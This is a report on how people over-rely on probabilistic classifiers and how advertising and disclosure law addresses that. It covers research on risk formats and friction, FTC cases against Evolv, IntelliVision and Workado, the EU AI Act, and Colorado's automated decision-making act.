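Designers can use the same information without asking the operator to interpret a number. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with one that always gave advice. People no longer have to decide when to listen, but someone must first collect data on where they go wrong without help.

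### "High risk", 20% or 20 in 100

Many tools replace the probability with a category, and people disagree about what the category means. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied the verbal scale used in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which terms such as "very likely" stand for defined ranges of probability. Readers took the terms to be less extreme than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numbers beside the words made interpretations more consistent, but the study did not test whether it changed decisions.

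A category can also lead people to assume facts about a person that the score doesn't contain. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court cited official guidance that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high on the program's violence scale even without any violent offence. A judge who saw only "high risk of violence" could reasonably assume the offender had been violent before. The judge who sentenced Loomis told him, without giving a percentage, that the risk assessments "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend".

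Even when a risk is given as a number, the format of the number affects decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence. The second wording probably led more clinicians to refuse because it brings to mind 20 violent people.

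Counts help people calculate a positive predictive value, as the experiments on natural frequencies showed, but this result shows that they can also change how alarming the same risk seems. Neither group of clinicians was wrong about the number, so the experiment can't show which format leads to better decisions. For the screening tool, "9 in 100 flags are correct" could make a flag seem more or less alarming, depending on whether the nurse pictures the nine ill patients or the 91 healthy ones. Printing both figures would be safer.

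### Notices that AI was used

Some notices disclose only that an organisation used AI, not how well it works. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who didn't disclose it. The experiments mostly measured trust in the person who had used AI, not in a classifier's output.

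In a survey of 142 people, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) presented health information written by either human professionals or a language model, and labelled it as coming from a professional or from AI regardless of who had written it. People trusted text labelled "AI" less, whoever had written it, but they trusted the language model's text more than the professionals' text. The AI label therefore lowered trust in the text that people would otherwise have trusted more. A laboratory study with 40 people supported the survey's findings.

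Trust can fall on average without becoming better calibrated. Suppose a nurse disagrees with a tool about 30 patients and follows it for 24 of them, chosen without regard to whether the tool is right. A notice then leads the nurse to follow it for only 18. The table shows how many of the 30 patients the nurse judges correctly.

| | Tool is right about 20 of the 30 | Tool is right about 10 of the 30 |
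|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 18 | 12 |
| After a general loss of trust (six fewer answers followed, at random) | 16 | 14 |
| After better calibrated trust (six fewer answers followed, all of them wrong) | 24 | 18 |

If nurses trust the tool less in general, patients benefit if it is usually wrong when it disagrees with the nurse, and are harmed if it is usually right. Better calibrated trust helps in both situations, but it requires information about individual cases, which a notice that reads "this result was produced using AI" doesn't provide.

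A notice that advice comes from AI may not reduce reliance much. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled "AI", but wrong advice still made them less accurate. A notice could be more valuable to the patient, who may not otherwise know there was a score to challenge.

### Making the operator decide first

"Friction" is any step that slows operators down before they accept the tool's answer. Usually, they must first record their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs, including one that made people wait for the AI's answer, with designs that only displayed the answer and an explanation. Friction made people less likely to follow wrong answers. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful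 thinking. A hospital that introduced such a step could therefore expect complaints, and the step might help some nurses more than others.

Other kinds of friction prompt people to reflect. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment with shopping summaries suggests that some sources lose more influence than others when people read them second. Customers' reviews could change an opinion that people had formed from an AI summary, but the summary couldn't change one they had formed from the reviews. If this carries over to hospitals, nurses should read the patient's record before they see the flag, whether or not they have to write anything down.

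The evidence from professionals is less favourable. In *Who Goes First?*, committing to an answer before seeing the advice made veterinary radiologists resist right advice as well as wrong. The one study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review favoured showing the advice first. The dermatologists who rejected so much good advice had all recorded an answer beforehand. The study does not show that this caused the rejections, but people are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down.

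The benefit of friction, like that of a general loss of trust, depends on how good the tool is. Friction also adds time to every case, including the large majority in which the person and the tool agree. A hospital could limit the delay by requiring the extra step only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### The remedies in order

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce wrong decisions, a stricter test than whether they change trust.

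| Rank | Remedy | Evidence for fewer wrong decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making operators decide or reflect before they accept the output | Several experiments found less copying of wrong answers, and one on guided reflection found better decisions overall | People also reject right answers, and results for professionals conflict |
| 2 | Stating that the tool makes errors, and how many | Fewer copied errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments | Lay people did an easy task whose answer they could check |
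| 3 | Confidence scores | Better adjusted trust, but little sign of better decisions | Operators may know nothing that the tool doesn't |
| 4 | Percentages or counts instead of categories | Better understanding, and changed decisions | No evidence here that the changed decisions were better |
| 5 | Lists of general cautions, as in *Loomis* | None in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's tests | Strong versions made people reject the better advice |
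| 6 | Notices that AI was used | None; they mainly lower trust | They contain no information about errors |

Friction ranks first, ahead of error warnings, because different research teams have tested it on different tasks, whereas the best results for error warnings come from one pair of researchers who used one invented disease. The order is debatable, and a trial could reverse it if doctors were told the tool's error rate and read real cases, some of which the tool got wrong.

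Detroit's rule that a match and a lineup are never enough for a warrant isn't in the table, because nobody has tested it in an experiment. Comparing arrests before and after the settlement wouldn't show whether the rule works either, since so few wrongful arrests become public. But there is good reason to expect the rule to change decisions more than the disclaimer it reinforced, because a detective can ignore a disclaimer without anyone noticing, while the settlement requires two supervisors to approve a file that must contain other evidence.

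## Rules on the words: advertising law and legal definitions of AI

A company in the United States can call a classifier "artificial intelligence" without approval, so long as it doesn't deceive buyers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national law against deceptive selling. Under the FTC's test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way (one that could affect the consumer's choice), according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim fooled any particular person. Sellers also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

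None of this requires the FTC to define AI. In a 2022 report to Congress, quoted in Holland & Knight's *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023), the agency wrote that "what matters more is output and impact". Michael Atleson, an FTC lawyer, wrote in 2023 that science fiction had "primed" people to accept what marketers say about AI, according to Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*. He also called the term ambiguous, and it is hard to prove that a claim is false when its key term is ambiguous.

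Calling a product "AI" is most clearly false when the product contains no AI or doesn't use it as advertised. Such cases have mostly come from securities regulators, who protect investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand. Calling a hospital's logistic regression screening tool "AI" would clearly not be false in this way, since many ordinary definitions of AI include logistic regression.

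### Three classifiers and their advertisements

The FTC's cases against sellers of classifiers have mainly been about performance claims. Evolv Technologies sells a walk-through scanner to stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 American schools. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. It also objected to the claim that AI made the scanner more accurate than a metal detector.

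In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, which is equivalent to lowering a threshold, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. That could mean the scanner stopped half of all people who carried no weapon, in which case a school with 1,000 students would search about 500 of them every morning. It could also mean that half of the alarms were false, which would be an excellent result, because weapons are so rare that even a good scanner should raise far more false alarms than true ones. Ferguson calls the figure a "false positive rate", which suggests the first meaning.

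Dori, a lawyer who advises technology companies, also quotes the complaint's claim that Evolv made "a very deliberate choice" to market the scanner as using AI. In the complaint's words, calling it a "weapons detection" system instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanner detects only metal and harmless metal objects can set it off. McDermott objected similarly to names that describe what a program's author hopes it does.

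Evolv had also advertised a test by a "fully independent third party". The complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from their report.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows it to make claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or its use of AI only if they are not misleading and reliable evidence supports them. The same rule covers claims implied by a product name. Evolv can therefore keep calling its scanner AI if it has the evidence, and the order doesn't require it to publish an error rate.

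Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had seen how the scanner performed. Most customers stayed, and schools and stadiums reported high satisfaction, according to NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*. They may have good reasons to be satisfied, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that the scanner finds weapons, because a school sees every false alarm but may learn of a missed knife only if somebody uses it.

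IntelliVision sells face recognition software for home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC challenged four of its claims:

| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | The software was not among the best hundred algorithms in government tests |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Rates of false positives and false negatives differed substantially by sex and race |
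| Training on millions of faces | Training on images of about 100,000 people, plus variants made from those images |
| A photograph or video cannot fool it | The company lacked adequate evidence |

In January 2025, the FTC approved the final order, which requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes any claim about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

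In the third case, the FTC alleged in April 2025 that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, while independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate. The model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's final order, approved that August, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such detectors without reliable evidence. Workado must also email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years.

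### When a true figure misleads

Suppose Workado's claim had been true, and the detector classified 98% of machine-written essays and 98% of human-written ones correctly. A school runs 1,000 essays through it, of which a machine wrote 50. The detector flags 49 of those and 19 of the 950 that students wrote themselves:

positive predictive value = 49 ÷ (49 + 19) ≈ 72%

More than a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent. A teacher who read "98% accurate" as "98 of 100 flags are right" would make much the same mistake as the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's study.

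Advertising law may already cover this mistake. Ferguson wrote a separate statement in the IntelliVision case because he didn't want the FTC to decide what "bias" means. He thought the meaning was open to philosophical and political dispute, and that unequal error rates were only one possible definition. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including that its error rates were equal. He relied on the FTC's 1984 policy on deception, which makes a seller liable if any reasonable meaning of a claim is false.

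By the same reasoning, if reasonable buyers would take "98% accurate" to mean that 98% of flags are right, a seller who advertises that figure should have to show that this is true or explain what the figure means. None of the three cases depends on this argument. If the FTC adopted it, sellers would have a reason to publish the positive predictive value and the base rate behind it, even without a new law from Congress.

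The argument would be harder to extend to the name "AI". The FTC would have to show that reasonable buyers take the name as a promise of general competence, that the promise is false and that it affects what they do. Participants in Langer and colleagues' study associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "sophisticated statistical model", but no more than "computer program". The American shoppers in Cicek's surveys were less willing to buy products described as AI, so a seller could reply that the term had put customers off.

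### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It asserts that AI companies have led consumers, explicitly and by implication, to expect the best output that technology and resources allow. Under the draft, a company that secretly steers its system towards ideological objectives could be deceiving consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The company could avoid liability by disclosing the steering prominently and persistently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

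The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that President Trump had ordered in December 2025. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even if it does, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

The proposal would do little about overtrust in classifiers. It exempts chatbots' "hallucinations" because they result from technical limits, not from a decision to steer. The screening tool's 891 false alarms also result from technical limits. If no better tool is feasible, the hospital's supplier has kept the supposed promise to produce the best possible output, even though 91% of the flags are wrong.

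The draft also says that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. This claim is about reliance and doesn't show what people believe the seller promised. Someone may skip the check because it takes too long.

Critics from across the political spectrum objected. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argued that the theory of an implied promise departs from the FTC's own policy on deception. He also saw a problem with the draft's claim that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, because a company that can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it does can probably obey both federal and state law.

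*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argued that the proposal would make the government an arbiter of truth, in violation of the First Amendment. The three digital rights groups compared it to a rule that a newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer. They also objected that the draft calls AI an umbrella term but applies one idea of accuracy to everything under it. Accuracy has a clear meaning for a medical classifier, whose answers can be checked against known diagnoses. Its meaning is less clear for a tool that evaluates job applications, and the groups consider it incoherent for a language model as a whole, because most prompts have no single correct answer. This difference is a good reason to regulate claims about classifiers separately, since the FTC can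 test a claim of 98% accuracy without deciding any political question.

The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shared the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state laws, but warned against using the law on deception to regulate algorithms' outputs. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* raised a different objection, disputing what it saw as the draft's assumption that correcting a system's biases makes the system less accurate.

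That dispute matters to companies like IntelliVision, which might have to set different thresholds for different groups to support a claim of equal error rates. Under the draft, somebody could call that adjustment undisclosed steering. A company that disclosed the adjustment would probably be safe from accusations of either an unsupported claim or undisclosed steering, but the draft gives it a new reason not to adjust its thresholds.

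### Calling it statistics

Advertising law mainly restrains sellers who exaggerate. Laws that impose duties on "AI systems" also give sellers a reason to avoid calling their products AI. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, applies only to software that meets its definition. The central requirement is that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A company may therefore prefer to describe its regression model to a regulator as "statistics", even if it would advertise the model as "AI".

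The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count programs that learn from labelled examples as AI systems, including spam filters, fraud detectors and diagnostic tools trained on medical images. A regression fitted to the records of past patients also learns from labelled examples. But the guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because these do not go beyond "basic data processing". According to the guidelines, many years of use could be one sign that a system does not go beyond such processing.

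Peljto and colleagues took this passage to mean that logistic regression is not AI. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only when it is used to make another computation run better, so a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits would still be an AI system. ICCL also points out that, under the Act's explanatory text, any system that enables "learning, reasoning or modelling" goes beyond basic data processing, and it calls the test of long use bizarre.

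ICCL's reading seems the better one. The guidelines describe basic data processing as following fixed, human-written rules without machine learning, whereas a fitting procedure finds a regression's weights from data. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a supplier can cite a sentence from the Commission in its defence.

The guidelines also exclude simple prediction systems, meaning those "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Their examples are trivial, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Taken literally, though, the exclusion also covers complex systems that perform no better than a simple rule. The supplier of an expensive neural network for predicting disease could argue that it wasn't AI because it performed so poorly, even though its mistakes would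 put patients at greater risk than a better network's would.

A supplier could not escape the Act just by relabelling its product, because under the guidelines, whether a system counts as AI depends on its architecture and functionality. The supplier would have to show that its method falls outside the definition or change the method, perhaps by replacing a neural network with a regression. That could be an improvement, since outsiders can inspect a regression more easily. But if the error rates stayed the same, patients would face just as many false alarms with fewer legal protections. The loophole gives suppliers an incentive to avoid the Act in this way, but it is unclear how many have tried.

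### Colorado changes its vocabulary

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed an act that replaces the state's 2024 law on "artificial intelligence systems" with rules on "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or classification, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The act applies when a tool materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, housing, lending or health care. Its duties, mostly to document tools and notify the people affected, begin on 1 January 2027.

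The definition doesn't ask how the program works, so it treats some tools very differently from the European guidelines:

| Tool | AI system under the EU guidelines? | Within Colorado's new act? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes, if it materially influences hiring |
| Logistic regression that does the same job | Disputed | Yes, on the same condition |
| Points formula written by a manager, which a computer adds up | Probably not | Apparently, on the same condition |
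| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Probably not, as it makes no consequential decision about anybody |

(Being an AI system has few consequences by itself in Europe. The Commission expects most such systems to face no requirements under the Act.)

A supplier therefore gains nothing in Colorado by calling the regression "statistics". Treating the first three tools alike makes sense, because a rejected applicant is in the same position whichever method produced the score. However, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published seven weeks after the governor signed the new act, still uses the old vocabulary, calling it Colorado's "Artificial Intelligence Act".

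One weakness of a definition by use is that its list of uses can omit important ones. The legislature's summary does not include arrests or bail among the consequential decisions, so the act would apparently not cover the kind of face match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest, even if the police relied on it heavily.

A hospital could also try to avoid the act through the word "materially", by saying that its nurses make the decisions and the score only informs them. But influence is easier to measure than intelligence. Suppose nurses order a second test for 20 of 100 patients when they see only the records, and for 60 of 100 similar patients when they also see the scores. Then the scores have changed at least 40 decisions, regardless of the hospital's policy on who decides. To show this, the attorney general would need records of decisions made before anyone saw a score, or a comparison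 group that never saw one.

### What a ban on the name would need

A government that wanted to restrict the name "AI" would first need to define it. It could reserve the name for systems that meet a legal standard, but if it adopted the European definition, most classifiers that learn from labelled data would qualify. Worse, buyers could reasonably think that a regulator had approved any system called "AI", which is the problem Everett and colleagues foresee with badges for "trustworthy" AI.

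Alternatively, a government could forbid the name "artificial intelligence" for all probabilistic classifiers. In Europe, advertisements would then have to avoid the term that the AI Act applies to the same products. In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The government may prohibit misleading advertisements, but courts demand a strong justification for restricting truthful ones. The government would have to show that the name misleads people, but in the one experiment that labelled a statistical model "AI", the label didn't change how much people followed the model's advice.

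Enforcement would be easier in one respect, because an official can see whether an advertisement contains "AI" without testing the product, whereas the FTC needed test results to challenge Workado's 98% accuracy claim. But companies could switch to "smart" or "cognitive", and the regulator would have to keep adding to its list of forbidden words.

The law would also have to settle what sellers should say instead. Requiring the obvious replacement, "statistical model", could increase trust in the kind of tool that worries critics, because study participants trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate staff. A government could let sellers keep the name "artificial intelligence" if they print the positive predictive value and base rate next to it. That would give buyers useful information, but somebody would have to check the figures, and the same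 rule would be just as useful for products that don't mention AI.

A more modest rule would let regulators treat a product as an AI system, whatever its method, if the company advertises it as AI. The advertisement would be the evidence, and the company could no longer call the product AI when selling it to a hospital and then deny that it is AI to a regulator. This rule would miss suppliers that had called their products "statistics" from the start, so it could only supplement a definition based on use.

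## Disclosure duties for high-stakes decision tools in Europe and the United States

Disclosure rules can serve both the operators of a tool and its decision subjects, the people whom the decisions are about. Operators need to know how often the tool's flags are wrong before they act on one. Decision subjects may not even know that a tool scored them, so they need to learn that first, then what data it used and how to challenge the result. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, would help both groups, since a nurse could check flags more carefully and a rejected job applicant would have a better argument. None of the main laws in Europe or the United States clearly requires anyone to state it.

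### Instructions for operators under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and criminal justice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

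Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the measure used, the known circumstances that could lower that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The Act therefore makes developers disclose some error figures before anyone uses the tool, but it leaves the choice of measure largely to them, so the screening tool's supplier could quote only the overall accuracy. A hospital might object that the instructions should also help it interpret the output, which overall accuracy doesn't do, but no court can settle that until the duties apply.

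The instructions go to an organisation, so the nurse who reads the flags may never see them. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output and choose to disregard it.

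Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people at a distance, such as face matching on street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second check may add little, because a false match usually looks like the culprit, so whatever fools the first checker will probably fool the second. If each checker would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, both would confirm 9% (0.30 × 0.30) if their mistakes were independent, but the true figure could be close to 30%. Detroit's settlement handles this better because it requires detectives to have evidence that doesn't depend on the match.

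None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names only this bias, when others, such as algorithm aversion, can also mislead overseers.

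Their main criticism is that the duty falls on developers, who control only some of the causes. A developer designs the screen and writes the instructions. The hospital decides how many patients a nurse sees in an hour, how much training nurses get and whether anyone holds them responsible for mistakes, all of which can affect automation bias. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of it. That reading is plausible, but a hospital that ignored it could point to the Act's wording.

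They also fear that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The Act requires effective oversight, so they think developers should have to make overreliance less likely. A notice may still help when people can easily see the right answer, as in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments. The Act doesn't distinguish between tools whose output an overseer can check at the time and tools whose output nobody can.

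Developers could also make overseers too distrustful. If a regulator can fine developers when overseers follow wrong output but not when they reject correct output, the safest design for developers is one that makes every result look doubtful. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers and decision subjects would be harmed when overseers then ignored correct output.

The duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the operator might have made the same mistake without the tool, as doctors often did in the simulated consultations. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions and records such as time stamps. If a recruiter confirmed 60 rejections in ten minutes, for example, an expert could say that ten seconds is not enough time to read an application.

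Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best safeguard, which is close to what Green proposed for government agencies. They doubt that European lawmakers would impose the cost of such tests for every high-risk system, and mention an expert-approved checklist as an alternative.

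Some developers could avoid the duty under Article 6, which exempts certain Annex III systems if the developer judges that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only check an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still defer to such a system. The exemption is narrower for classifiers that score people, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

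### What Europeans can find out about a decision

Deployers of systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act must tell people when they use one to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention error rates.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. If the hospital's screening tool is high-risk because it is a medical device, the hospital will receive accuracy figures under Article 13, but the patient will have no right to an explanation. A rejected job applicant will have that right, but will not receive the accuracy figures that the employer has.

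Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender's later decision depends decisively on it. A bank therefore can't avoid this result just by having an employee sign each refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

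### Colorado's documents and notices

Duties under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* begin on 1 January 2027. Developers must give deployers documents that describe a tool's intended uses, inappropriate uses, categories of training data and known limitations, with instructions for using, monitoring and reviewing it, but the list doesn't include error rates. The act could therefore require less disclosure from developers who don't test their tools. A developer who knows that 91% of a tool's flags are false alarms would arguably have to disclose this as a known limitation, but one who has never tested the tool has no such figure to disclose.

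In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing, including the methods and results, or state that they had done none. The draft rules released with the notice in August left this out and included only a general requirement that documents give deployers accurate expectations of a tool's known limitations and risks. Requiring developers to disclose that they had done no testing would warn buyers and add almost no work for developers.

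People subject to these decisions get information at two points. Before using the tool, the deployer must notify them that it uses such a tool, but a prominent public notice or a link near the transaction is enough. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version, developer and data sources, how to correct wrong data, and how to request a human review.

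The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require these explanations to be quite specific. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a tool scored the tenant's risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the risk score and the data behind it, in this case the tenant's rental history and credit score. The tenant could then check whether the rental history was right.

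But the score of 82 is as hard to interpret as the essay detector's "AI content: 87%". Suppose only 15 of every 100 tenants with scores near 82 damage anything. That rate would be the tenant's best argument, but the draft doesn't require the landlord to disclose it or even find it out. The landlord could add statistics, such as how many people received each score, but these would show how unusual the tenant's score was, not how often such scores are wrong. The act also gives people a right to correct the facts that went into a prediction or score, but not the prediction or score itself.

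### When a score counts as influence

These duties apply only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. In August the Department of Law considered two definitions. Under the first, any influence that wasn't trivial would count. Under the second, the output would have to be a substantial factor, and it might not count if other information had played a significantly larger role. The October draft adopts the second, according to a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

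Both definitions presume that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it. The deployer can rebut this with evidence. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a recruiter working alone would reject 80 of 100 applicants, and a tool also rates 80 of them as unsuitable. Even if the two judgements were unrelated, they would agree on about 64 rejections:

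0.80 × 0.80 × 100 = 64

The law would presume that the score had influenced all 64, although it might have influenced none. Crenshaw is right about the logic, but only the employer can keep records of how the recruiter reached each decision, so it is reasonable to expect the employer to produce them.

Under the first definition, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score. That would have given employers a reason to add the kind of friction that reduced overreliance in several experiments. The second definition emphasises whether the recruiter reviewed other substantial information. This is harder to verify, because a recruiter can open an application without letting it affect the decision.

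The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply criteria people have set in advance, such as threshold-based eligibility checks. This is reasonable for a simple income limit. But people also set a classifier's threshold in advance, so deployers could be tempted to claim a loosely worded exclusion for a tool that rejects everyone below a certain score.

### A second look in Colorado

Anyone who gets an adverse outcome can request a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The act also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This requirement goes further than the European duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, because it concerns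 what reviewers do. But it applies only after an adverse outcome and a request, so the recruiter who made the first decision may have followed the score every time.

The August draft would bar reviewers from using automated decision tools in their reviews. Deployers would also have to record each reviewer's training, the time of the review and the reasons for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will need this sort of evidence.

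Another example in the draft shows how little a review might achieve. A customer asks for a review after a shop's tool refuses them a credit card. The reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, so no further review is necessary. But a probabilistic classifier can work properly and still be wrong about somebody. The screening tool is working as designed when it raises its 891 false alarms, so a reviewer who looked only for malfunctions would uphold all of them.

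### Exemptions, enforcement and a lawsuit

Hospitals in Colorado will rarely need to argue about the word "materially", because the act exempts health-care organisations that are subject to federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions, and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. A hospital must give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can combine with its other notices. It must give them further information if a tool determines who gets financial assistance. Neither the nurse nor the patient would learn about the screening tool's errors from these disclosures.

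For the organisations it covers, the act relies more on disclosure than the 2024 law it replaces. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops that law's requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and its duty of reasonable care. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that legislators adopt disclosure instead of stronger rules seems to apply here.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, offenders get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and complains that this gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. EPIC, the advocacy group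 whose staff criticised human-like language about chatbots, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have done so by early December. It is also somewhat unclear whether enforcement is on hold. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that it was suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April over the 2024 law. But in a letter written later in October, Crenshaw asked for a grace period, which businesses would hardly need if enforcement of the new act were already suspended. The FTC's draft policy statement on accuracy can't repeal a state's act, regardless of its position on federal law overriding state laws.

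### California's test of the human reviewer

When Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the two states' rules in late November, in *A view from DC*, both were still due to take effect on 1 January. California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only to tools that make significant decisions without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

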